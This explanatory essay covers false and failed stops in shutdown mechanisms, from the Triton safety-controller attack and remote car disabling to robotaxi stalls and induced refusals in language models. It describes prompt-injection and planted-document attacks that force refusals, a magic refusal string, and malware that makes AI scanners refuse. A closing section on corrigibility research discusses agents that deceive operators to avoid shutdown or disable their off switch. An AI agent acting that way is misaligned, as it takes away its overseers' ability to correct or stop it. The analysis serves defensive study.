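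Using different software in each channel would make the intruder's work harder, particularly if engineers programmed each channel from a separate workstation, but the plant would have several systems to maintain and more opportunities for ordinary mistakes. For some hazards, a mechanical device is a simpler second line of defense. A spring-loaded relief valve has no program for an intruder to rewrite and opens when the pressure exceeds its setting.

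### The key on the controller

A Triconex controller has a physical key switch. Engineers can load a new program when the switch is in the "program" position, but the controller should reject changes to its program in the "run" position. The Triton intruders could overwrite only controllers that someone had left in program mode. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis of Triton under another name, reported that run mode would have blocked the change.

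The key protects against remote intruders because someone has to be at the controller to turn it. This is inconvenient for engineers, who may have a ten-minute walk to the controller, according to Darknet Diaries, and have to go back when the work is done. Leaving the key in the program position saves the trip and has no visible effect on production.

Official advice after the attack therefore focuses on how staff handle the key day to day. The FBI recommends locked cabinets, formal procedures for changing the key's position, regular audits of the physical keys, and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that staff should remove the key and store it securely.

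Operators will soon stop noticing an alarm that stays on for weeks. It would work better if a plant allowed program mode only during scheduled jobs and sent someone to the cabinet if the alarm went off at any other time.

The key protects a controller that is still clean, but turning it back does not undo an intrusion. CISA found that once Triton had altered a controller, the intruders could command it from the safety network regardless of the key's position. The controller's software enforces the key's setting, and the intruders had changed that software. Ransomware gangs gain a similar advantage over security software once they control the kernel.

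Dragos initially reported that the malware exploited no vulnerability in Schneider's products, but Schneider's investigators then found that it used one the company had not known about. Schneider fixed the flaw in a new version of the controller in June 2018. In 2022 the FBI warned that older versions were still in use.

### Separate networks

Keeping the safety system on its own network would have removed the intruders' route to it. The FBI advises plants never to connect the workstations that program safety controllers to any other network. If the control room needs readings from the safety system, a one-way gateway can send them out without letting anything back in. Laptops and USB drives can still carry malware onto an isolated network, so the FBI also advises staff to scan them before connecting them.

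Experts disagreed about whether the plant or the rules were at fault. The safety engineer Mostia (2018), in *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks*, blamed the plant for letting the control and safety systems share engineering terminals and for leaving the switch in program mode, which in his view violated basic principles of safety design and operation. He also criticized a news article on the attack for stirring up public fear. The ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, pointed instead to a lack of clear standards requiring companies to separate control and safety networks.

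Mostia explains Petro Rabigh better, because engineers already knew that safety systems should be independent and that the switch should not stay in program mode. The ISA's point explains why other plants might have made the same choices. A shared workstation is cheaper and more convenient, and a manager who sees no explicit rule against sharing one may not think of it as a safety decision.

### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

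In 2026 intruders tampered with shutdown functions in much more ordinary equipment: programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. The FBI described the attacks in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with CISA and other agencies in April and updated in July. Owners had connected some of the controllers directly to the internet. At water, energy and local government sites, intruders changed the controllers' programs and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Some changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone being warned.

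At one site the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Prosecutors accuse the Triton group of seeking much the same result. The 2026 intruders needed far less skill to reach the controllers, because these were exposed to the internet. Falsified screens also make the advice about alarms less useful, because an operator who relies on one may never see that a switch is in the wrong position.

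The agencies tell owners to take controllers off the public internet and, where a controller has a physical switch, to keep it in the run position except during updates. In July they added a caution missing from the earlier Triton advice, that staff should check the program before turning the switch to run. Run mode locks in whatever the controller already contains, including an intruder's changes. The agencies recommend comparing the program with a known good copy and checking that a backup is clean before restoring from it.

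In January 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners in six other countries published broader advice, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. They ask owners to justify each connection to industrial equipment before building it, and to consider whether it could compromise safety mechanisms. Owners should also consider whether an outage in a business system could stop the plant, a false stop that the company would have designed into its own network. Where possible, a connection should be active only when someone needs it. For critical security controls and obsolete systems, the agencies suggest that it may be appropriate to allow administration only in person. They also call for a plan to isolate the plant in an emergency.

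Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, is changing the standards it inspects companies against. In *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443*, two of its inspectors, Evans and Buttrick (2025), presented the move from OG86, the regulator's own guidance, used since 2017, to an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Under these standards, companies group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the paths between them, so a safety system can have its own zone. The engineering company Capula says the change starts on April 1, 2026, for the sites with the greatest potential for a major accident.

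Written rules may not change much by themselves. The main international standard for safety instrumented systems has required a security risk assessment since 2016, the year before Triton. Yet Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* (2026) reports that companies commonly leave this assessment to their IT departments, and that cyber risks rarely appear in engineers' studies of what could go wrong in a plant. Those studies usually count the safety system as protection against each hazard. After Triton, engineers should also study each hazard assuming that an intruder has already altered the safety system.

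## Remote disabling by former employees and intruders

A former car-dealership worker in Texas needed only a colleague's password to stop more than 100 cars, because the dealership had already installed a system for disabling them remotely. Authentication did not protect the cars because the commands were genuine and came from a valid account. The Triton intruders, by contrast, had to write malware for one particular safety controller.

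### Cars that would not start in Austin

Texas Auto Center in Austin sold cars to people who would not otherwise have qualified for credit. According to the ABA Journal's *Rogue Repo Man Allegedly Disabled 100 Cars Remotely in Hack Attack*, buyers in return let the dealership install a device under the dashboard that could disable the ignition or sound the horn if they missed payments. The horn also helped repossession agents find cars they thought the owners were hiding.

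In February 2010 the dealership laid off a 20-year-old employee and closed his account. Police said he then logged in with a former colleague's password. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that around the middle of the month, employees noticed strange changes in the business records, such as the sale of a 2009 vehicle to the dead rapper Tupac Shakur. Soon customers were calling because their cars would not start or their horns would not stop honking. Some had to disconnect the battery to silence the horn. Others paid for tow trucks or missed work and lost wages.

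The intruder first looked up particular customers, according to a Wired report quoted in Schneier's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (2010). He then found a list of all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device and worked through it alphabetically. The dealership at first suspected mechanical problems, much as the engineers at Petro Rabigh had blamed a broken part. The trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010).

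Employees also discovered that someone had ordered $130,000 of parts and equipment from the maker of the devices. Police traced the sabotage to the former employee's computer, arrested him on March 17 and charged him with felony breach of computer security. A manager at the dealership thought the man had meant it as a harmless prank.

### A lockout tied to one employee's account

Davis Lu was a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from 2007 to 2019. After a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and system access, he began to sabotage the company's systems. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes how his code crashed servers and deleted coworkers' profile files. Lu also wrote a kill switch that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account in Active Directory, the Microsoft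 system that held its user accounts.

On September 9, 2019, the company put Lu on leave and asked him to surrender his laptop. The kill switch went off and affected thousands of users worldwide. The Justice Department's earlier announcement, *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer’s Computer Systems and Deleting Data*, dates his termination to that day, but he was employed until October according to both announcements, so it is more likely that he was put on leave.

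Lu's code followed the keep-alive principle and stayed dormant as long as his own account was active. Companies disable departing employees' accounts to prevent sabotage, but disabling Lu's account triggered the code. To avoid the lockout, the company would have had to find the code before disabling his account.

The evidence against Davis Lu included the code's name, which abbreviated the question "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory?", and a search history showing that he had researched how to hide processes and delete files quickly. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, which carries up to ten years in prison. In August a judge sentenced him to four years, followed by three years of supervised release, and left restitution to be decided later, according to *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, from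 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### The wiping of Stryker's computers

Large companies manage their employees' laptops and phones through a central service such as Microsoft Intune. An administrator can use it to install software, change settings or erase a device, for example when a laptop is lost. On March 11, 2026, intruders used the erase function against Stryker, a medical technology company in Michigan.

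Estimates of how many devices were wiped differ widely. SOCRadar, a security company, cites a BleepingComputer report in which an unnamed source close to the investigation said the intruders had wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* gives a figure of more than 200,000 without a source, and Cybersecurity Dive mentions only thousands. The estimate of 80,000 has the clearest origin, though one anonymous source is weak evidence.

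The intruders reportedly took over an administrator's account and used it to create another with the highest level of access, though Stryker has not confirmed this. Stryker first told customers that it had found no malware, but on March 23 it reported in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity, and that the file could not spread to other machines.

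A group calling itself Handala claimed responsibility for the attack and described it as retaliation for cyberattacks on Iran and its allies. The Justice Department says Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security controlled the website where the claim appeared. The department did not name the victim in its announcement, but the date and details match the attack on Stryker.

Stryker said its medical products remained safe to use, but its ordering, manufacturing and shipping systems were disrupted. Some operations that needed custom-made parts had to be rescheduled because of shipping delays. Prosecutors said some Maryland hospitals had suspended their connections to the company as a precaution. Clinicians there had to rely on radio consultation and verbal descriptions, which in some cases interfered with emergency care.

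The hospitals' precaution may have been unnecessary, since Stryker found no sign that the intruders had reached its customers' systems. But the hospitals couldn't check this themselves in the first days, and Stryker's early assurance about malware turned out to be wrong.

Stryker's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) reported that the company was fully operational again by April 9, and that the attack had a material effect on first-quarter results but not on the full-year forecast. Its chief executive, Kevin Lobo, later told investors that the attack had knocked the company out for almost a month. MedTech Dive reported that he did not expect the order backlog to be manageable until the end of the third quarter.

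A week after the attack, CISA (2026) published advice to which Microsoft and Stryker contributed. The agency recommended that companies give each administrator only the permissions the job requires, including limits on which devices the administrator can act on. It also recommended using sign-in methods that resist phishing and requiring a second administrator account to approve sensitive actions such as wiping a device.

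### Anderson and Fuloria on the electricity meter

Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, and his colleague Shailendra Fuloria warned about central off switches for smart gas and electricity meters in a 2010 paper called "Who controls the off switch?" Utilities wanted the meters so they could take readings remotely, control supply when demand was high, and move customers who persistently failed to pay onto a higher tariff (The Register, 2010). Anderson and Fuloria argued that this remote control created a "strategic vulnerability", because hackers might use it to switch off parts of the energy supply.

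Remote disabling is dangerous because each extra disconnection takes little effort. A utility without remote control has to send a technician to each home, so cutting off a million homes takes a million visits. With a central switch, it takes little more effort than cutting off one. A hostile government wouldn't bother with a single household's meter, but it might spend years trying to reach the system that controls all of them. The man in Austin had the same advantage on a small scale, since he only had to go down a list, while a repossession agent has to find each car. The argument applies to any large group of devices that share an off switch, and would apply to AI chips if they had one.

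Utilities could avoid the risk by leaving the switch out, but they would lose its everyday benefits. They could instead keep it and make it slower or harder to use by requiring a second person's approval, imposing a delay or limiting how many devices anyone can switch off in a given time.

### Two-person approval

If the dealership had required a second employee to approve every command to disable a car, the man in Austin would have needed a second password, or a former colleague willing to approve disabling the car of a customer who had paid. The delay would have done the dealership little harm, because debt collection is rarely urgent.

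With an approval rule, one stolen account would not have been enough to erase anything at Stryker. But if the intruders did create a new administrator account, they could have used one account to approve the other's requests. The rule therefore also has to cover creating administrators and changing the rule itself. CISA's advice partly does this by extending approval to changes in administrators' roles and the service's configuration.

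Lu's lockout triggered automatically, so there was no command for a colleague to refuse. The equivalent safeguard is code review, in which a second developer reads each change before it goes live. A reviewer would have had good reason to question code that checked whether one particular employee's account was active. Review would have worked only if Lu could not install code without it.

In an emergency, the second approver may be asleep or on a plane. Suppose each administrator has a 90 percent chance of being reachable in time, and an intruder has a 1 percent chance of stealing any one account. If these chances are independent, the possible rules compare as follows.

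| Who can order a stop | Staff cannot order it in time | An intruder can order it |
|---|---|---|
| One particular administrator | 10% | 1% |
| Two particular administrators together | 19% | 0.01% |
| Any one of five administrators | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| Any two of five administrators | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Requiring two particular people to approve a stop nearly doubles the chance that it fails. Allowing any two of five to approve it makes both failed and wrongful stops much rarer than relying on one person. A stop then fails only if fewer than two of the five can be reached. If each person has a 0.1 chance of being unreachable, the probability of this is 0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴, or 0.00046. Real administrators are less independent than this calculation assumes. One phishing campaign may fool several of them, and an outage of the company's phone system could make all five unreachable.

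Two-person approval is unsuitable where seconds matter, but it is more reasonable for a command that would stop thousands of devices at once.

### Delays and reversible stops

Delaying a shutdown command gives people time to notice if it is false and cancel it. The dealership's system could have warned drivers a day before disabling their cars. Customers who had paid would have called to complain, and the dealership could have reset its passwords before anyone was stranded. A driver who had defaulted would have gained a day to hide the car, though the device contained a GPS tracker.

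The length of the delay would have mattered a great deal for Stryker, where the reported wiping ran from 1 to 4 a.m. in Michigan. A two-hour delay would have helped only if someone was on duty to see the warning. An intruder with full administrative access might also have shut out the staff who could cancel the command. Topping (2026), in *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*, reports on an engineer who received 32 months in prison for a 2023 attack that cut off administrators' access to his employer's network and came with a demand for $750,000. A useful delay therefore needs at least one person who can cancel commands and whom the other administrators can't remove.

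A simple delay would not have stopped Lu's code. The code appears to have been in place for about five weeks before it went off, and nobody acted on it in that time. A delay on the lockout itself, with a warning to the staff, could have helped, but only if a system that Lu could not alter had enforced it.

Delays do the most harm when the stop is urgent. If a thief has an unlocked laptop full of patient records, six hours is enough time to copy them. Companies can reduce this harm by delaying only the stops that can't be reversed. An administrator could lock the laptop at once, and the system could wait six hours before erasing it. An intruder could still lock every laptop in the company, which would be a serious false stop, but the data would survive and staff could unlock the machines once they regained control.

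Electricity meters are harder to protect with a delay. A utility can easily give a week's notice before it disconnects someone over a debt, but it may have only minutes to reduce the load when demand is about to exceed supply. Any delay long enough to expose an intruder would make the switch useless for that purpose.

### Rate limits

If remote disabling is limited to *r* devices an hour, an intruder with *t* hours of access can disable at most *r* × *t* devices. With a limit of 100 an hour, the intruders at Stryker could have erased at most 300 devices in three hours, instead of the reported 80,000. The company would still have been breached, but it probably would not have lost a month of production. Few companies lose close to 100 laptops an hour, so ordinary use would seldom reach the limit.

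A limit of five cars a day would have stretched the Austin attack on 100 cars over 20 days. More usefully, the system could have raised an alarm when someone reached the limit, while the dealership still thought the cars had mechanical problems.

A similar limit on lockouts might have let most of Lu's coworkers keep working while administrators looked for the cause. Whether it would have helped depends on how his code locked people out, which the Justice Department's announcements do not explain. If the code interfered with the login system itself, a limit inside that system would not have stopped it.

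Limiting shutdowns to *r* devices an hour also slows the owner when there is a good reason to stop everything. Stopping *N* devices takes *N*/*r* hours, so halving the limit halves the damage an intruder can do in a given time but doubles the time a legitimate shutdown takes. At 100 an hour, stopping 80,000 devices would take more than a month. A company with malware spreading through its laptops needs to disconnect them within minutes. It could set a high limit for disconnecting devices and a low one for erasing them, or let two administrators lift the limit together. The second option would not protect the company if an intruder controlled two administrator accounts.

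Someone outside the intruder's reach also has to enforce the limit. If an ordinary administrator can raise it in the settings, so can anyone who steals that administrator's account. Microsoft runs Intune as a cloud service, so it could control the limit itself and raise it only after calling a contact at the customer's company. A company that needed to exceed the limit in an emergency would have to wait for that call.

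## Robotaxis and language models stopped by outsiders

Outsiders can stop some AI products without a password or any technical skill. Robotaxis halt when their surroundings seem too uncertain, and language models refuse requests that look dangerous. Anyone who can create that uncertainty or make a request look dangerous can cause a false stop. Two-person approval and rate limits, which might have slowed the intruders at Stryker, are little help because the product stops by its own rules, without anyone sending a shutdown command.

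### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The cars belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) attributes dozens of these stops to an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel and says each car stayed still until someone removed the cone. On July 8, a Mission Local reporter accompanied four members on bicycles, who reached their third car little more than an hour after they met.

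Activists triggered the robotaxi's fail-safe by placing a cone on its hood, which confuses the car's sensors, according to Hope (2023) in *Self-Driving Taxis Targeted by Activists in San Francisco*. Companies often program autonomous vehicles to stop and request remote help when uncertain, as the engineer Philip Koopman explained in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The car therefore stopped as designed, since an unexpected object on the hood could also be wreckage from a collision, or a person, and driving on could kill someone.

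The cone needed no authentication, like the radio signal that stopped Polish trains. Someone had to walk up to each car, though, so a few cyclists could stop several cars in an evening but not a whole fleet.

A Waymo spokesperson called the protest vandalism, disputed the group's account of how the cars work and said the company would notify law enforcement, according to The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones*. In KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, Cruise pointed to the free rides it gave late-night workers. KQED reported that the activists were unsure whether disabling the cars with cones was legal and spoke to reporters only anonymously.

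At the time of the protest, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, was about to rule on whether the companies could run more cars in the city and operate around the clock, according to TechSpot. City officials had counted ninety incidents involving the two companies' cars since January, and emergency crews had warned that stalled cars could delay them. The commission still approved Waymo's commercial service in August.

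### Fleets that stopped without an attacker

The large robotaxi stoppages of 2025 and 2026 apparently resulted from faults, traffic or weather, not attacks, but they show how much disruption an attacker could cause by creating similar conditions.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a confirmation request to a remote employee and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But from about 5 p.m., requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service an hour later.

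Waymo (2026) later reported figures to the state commission for noon to 11 p.m. The 829 cars that operated in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars.

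The most serious harm came from a few cars that hindered emergency services, at least three according to SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo apologized but would not disclose how many remote operators it had for each car. Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so employees might have to free them in a particular order.

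More than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some riders stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they could not open the doors or were afraid to step into heavy traffic. It describes a malfunction but gives no cause, so this case is the hardest to classify.

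Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). On November 18, robotaxis stalled on flooded streets. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m.

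### How a refusal ends a response

Developers train language models to decline dangerous requests, so a model may respond with a refusal. Many companies also run a separate safety filter that checks the model's input and output. If the filter detects forbidden content, it can cut the response off mid-sentence. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude response cut off this way ends with a code that the developer's software has to recognize as a refusal.

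Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* explains that the company's filters screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that they occasionally block legitimate requests.

An outsider can cause such mistakes on purpose. A model receives the user's question and any attached documents as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish who wrote which words. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarize a web page in which a stranger has hidden a request for help with a weapon. The filter may detect that request and block the summary, even though the employee did nothing wrong and may never see the hidden text.

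### Blocking a user's requests through the filter

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) measured how often an attacker could provoke these false stops. They collected harmless requests, including general questions, programming problems and math exercises. In their main experiments, the attacker could add short text to the template that a user's software wraps around every request, for example by exploiting a flaw in the software. The filter then judged the request and the added text together.

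With access to its internal parameters, the researchers got Llama Guard 3, an openly available filter, to block more than 97 percent of requests. The added text was about 30 characters long and did not look obviously dangerous. Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable than the original Llama Guard, so its developers had apparently not been testing for this problem. Without access to the parameters, the researchers got at most 87 percent of requests blocked on Llama Guard 3, 53 percent on the language model GPT-3.5 and 16 percent on GPT-4o.

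### Planting documents that cause refusals

Many AI assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add a document to the collection, perhaps by editing a public wiki, does not need access to the user's software to attack the assistant.

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted texts that contained an obviously forbidden request. GPT-4 refused 79 percent of the harmless questions in one dataset and about 25 percent in two others. Newer models largely ignore such crude texts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, tried the same method on GPT-5.2, and the method blocked only 2 to 6 percent of questions.

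Li and colleagues' own method blocked 68.5 to 94.5 percent of questions on GPT-5.2, depending on the dataset, with one planted document per question. These documents contain no instructions to the model. They present the subject of a harmless question as risky or restricted, and the model's safety training leads it to refuse. The researchers refined the documents on one model and then used them unchanged against others. Across nine models, the documents blocked between 46 and 94.5 percent of questions. Companies train their models to refuse similar things, so switching to another vendor would not reliably solve the problem.

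The experiments used public question sets and did not test a live service. An attacker would also need a separate document for each question, so the method is better suited to suppressing answers on a chosen topic than to shutting down a whole assistant.

### A test string that became an off switch

Anthropic accidentally gave outsiders a simpler way to stop Claude. Its documentation included a string of characters that made Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. But the string also worked in text from strangers. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that one copy could block a conversation indefinitely, because programs often resend the whole history to the model with each new message.

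clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, describes a real case in the voice of an AI agent that ran on Claude. Someone left the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, with a comment about testing the "claude killswitch". Whenever the agent's scheduled program fetched the page, the session ended without an error message. It took twelve hours to find the cause.

Website owners could use the string too. One of them, aphyr, put it on web pages to make Claude end any conversation in which it read them. An owner may have good reason to keep an AI model off a site, but ending the conversation also interrupted whatever else the user was doing in it. The security researcher Olejnik pointed out a less defensible use, hiding the string in a document to end an automated review before any checks have run.

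According to Frichette, Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026, and the string no longer triggers the refusal. The fix does not stop attackers from provoking refusals with text that looks dangerous.

### Malware that makes its inspector refuse

Some developers ask a language model to inspect a software package before they install it. In June 2026, *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) described a version of the Shai-Hulud worm that exploited this practice. The file opened with a passage about weapons, which had no effect on the worm but could trigger a safety filter.

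Cohen's company, JFrog, gave the file to several models. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every setup, while Gemini's blocked it in the developer interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified the malicious code. In the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the malware correctly before the filter erased its answer.

ESET found the same trick in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The group apparently expected the target to use an AI scanner.

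If the company's software treats a missing answer as a clean result, wrongly stopping the scanner lets malware past this check. Conventional malware detection still works on these files, as Schneier (2026) notes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*.

### Recovering without causing a failed stop

A product that can recover by itself will be back in use soonest. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo began telling its cars which areas had lost power, so that they would cross dark intersections with fewer requests for human confirmation. This should prevent many false stops, but with fewer human checks, a car may enter an intersection when it should have waited. The added risk is probably small, given how many dark intersections the cars had already crossed. Letting a car drive off with an unidentified object on its hood would be much more dangerous.

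Software that automatically retries refused requests also gives an attacker more chances to get a dangerous one past the filter. If the filter misses 2 percent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, or about 18 percent for ten attempts. It is safer to remove the text that caused the refusal, retry once and then ask a person.

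Human review adds little risk of a failed stop if the reviewers have enough time. If 90 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer only 60, 900 requests will be waiting after half an hour, and the newest will wait another 15 minutes. An attacker could create such a backlog, and hurried reviewers might then approve requests without looking properly. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that it can act before the backlog becomes too long.

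Automated review is faster but may repeat the original mistake. When Li and colleagues tested a second check on each refusal, the share of blocked questions on one dataset fell only from 76.3 to 75.9 percent. The planted documents contained a plausible reason to refuse.

Partial restriction keeps some of the product working. During the blackout, Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, which is less disruptive than waiting in an intersection. An AI assistant could set aside a suspicious document and answer from the others, or keep answering questions but lose the ability to run programs. Any function that stays on can still do harm, so partial restriction carries a higher risk of a failed stop than a full halt does. For example, a car with a blocked sensor could hit someone while pulling over.

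Software that runs a language model can handle untrusted text separately from the user's request. It marks a document as material to examine, checks it before the model reads it, and leaves it out if it contains forbidden content, so the user can still get an answer from other sources. This makes the filter more likely to miss a dangerous request only if it ignores documents altogether, because a user could hide the request in an attachment. Checking the model's output as well would reduce that risk.

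Separate checks do not catch everything. Li and colleagues screened new documents for hidden instructions before adding them to the collection, but their attack documents contained none and still blocked 62 percent of questions on average.

Changing the filter itself can be the most dangerous remedy. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defenses, which reduced false stops under attack but cut detection of unsafe text to below 30 percent. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes the reverse effect, in which models trained to refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too. Better methods may ease this trade-off. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) reduced unnecessary refusals while preserving legitimate ones by adjusting models' internal processing as they answered.

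Malware scanners need a stricter rule because a refusal may let an attacker in. Cohen advises companies to treat a refusal as no result and send the file to conventional tools or a person. ESET likewise recommends further checks whenever a scanner produces no output. Holding the file until those checks finish lowers the risk of letting malware through but delays some harmless software. Cohen also recommends treating the planted text as evidence that the package is malicious, since a legitimate package has no reason to contain text written to manipulate a scanner.

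## Designs for an AI agent that leaves its off switch alone

An AI agent that can plan ahead and run commands on a computer might try to disable its off switch if it expected a shutdown to keep it from finishing its task. Researchers have proposed several designs for agents that would have no reason to do this. Most exist only as mathematics, but researchers have tested a few in simple experiments.

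### Why an agent might prevent its shutdown, or cause it

A robot fetching coffee could resist shutdown without fearing death, just by calculating that it can't deliver the coffee once someone has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes this example from its co-author Stuart Russell, a computer scientist. The same reasoning applies to almost any task.

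Most of this research treats an agent as a system that scores every possible outcome, weights each score by its probability, and picks the action with the highest total. Saying that the agent "prefers" something means only that it would choose it.

An obvious remedy is to award the agent points for shutting down when someone presses a button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proved in *Corrigibility* (2015) that the agent may try to prevent the press if the award is too small, or to cause it if the award is too large. Suppose the agent's task is worth 10 points if it keeps running, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10 percent by deceiving its operators or raise it to 90 percent by alarming them. Either trick takes effort that loses it 1 point if it keeps running.

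| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the agent gets no points for shutting down, it deceives its operators to stay on. If it gets 20, it alarms them so that they switch it off, and Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do harm on purpose to make them press the button. At 10 points it leaves the button alone, but the right number changes whenever the agent's prospects do. If it won a lottery and could achieve far more, 10 points would no longer be enough to keep it from resisting shutdown.

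Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, extended these results to a wider class of agents and found that patience makes the problem worse. An agent that cares about distant results will sacrifice more now to influence whether its off switch is pressed later, but an impatient agent is of little use for long projects.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves its programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it rewrites itself or creates other agents.

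For an agent with a shutdown button, they turned this into five requirements on how it scores outcomes. The scoring should:

1. give the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button;
2. give it no reason to prevent a press;
3. give it no reason to cause one;
4. give it reason to create other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise leave it to pursue its normal task.

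Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalized for deception or for blocking its shutdown button would look for other ways to influence its operators that the penalty didn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. In their view, a good design removes the agent's incentive to resist instead of counteracting it.

"Shut down" needs a definition, because an agent constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of its heavy machinery the moment someone pressed the shutdown button.

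### Utility indifference

Utility indifference, an idea of the researcher Stuart Armstrong, keeps the points for shutting down at the right number automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent receives its score for shutting down plus a compensation *f*:

*f* = (expected score if nobody presses) − (expected score for shutting down if someone does).

The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not it is shut down. It is like an employee whose severance pay always equals the wages they would have earned, so they gain nothing by keeping the job or by getting fired. If the agent wins the lottery, its compensation for being shut down rises to match.

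Soares and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not accept even a tiny loss to make a press more or less likely. Until someone presses the button, the agent works as though nobody ever could, as *Human Control* (2023) also points out.

The agent therefore has no reason to keep the switch working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines and could, with a little extra work, make them halt when someone presses the switch. It won't do that work, however dangerous the machines would be if they kept running, because its compensation already covers any points it would lose. If an intruder broke the switch, the agent would have no reason to repair it or tell anyone.

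An agent designed to be indifferent to shutdown might even dismantle its off switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers an agent that could put the switch's hardware to a slightly more profitable use. In the simple version of indifference that the paper examines, any gain, however small, makes the agent avoid the button.

A stranger flaw comes from how the agent calculates its compensation. Suppose it will earn 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an expected score of 5. It could also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score if nobody presses it would be 10. The agent would receive that amount as compensation after tails, so it builds the arm to guarantee itself 10 points. Soares and colleagues thought calculating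 the compensation differently might fix this. They considered the neglect of the switch harder to fix, because it follows from the compensation itself. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents a later design that aims to meet all five requirements.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their robot tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is, so it can learn from the human's decision to press the switch.

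In the off-switch game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a score of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

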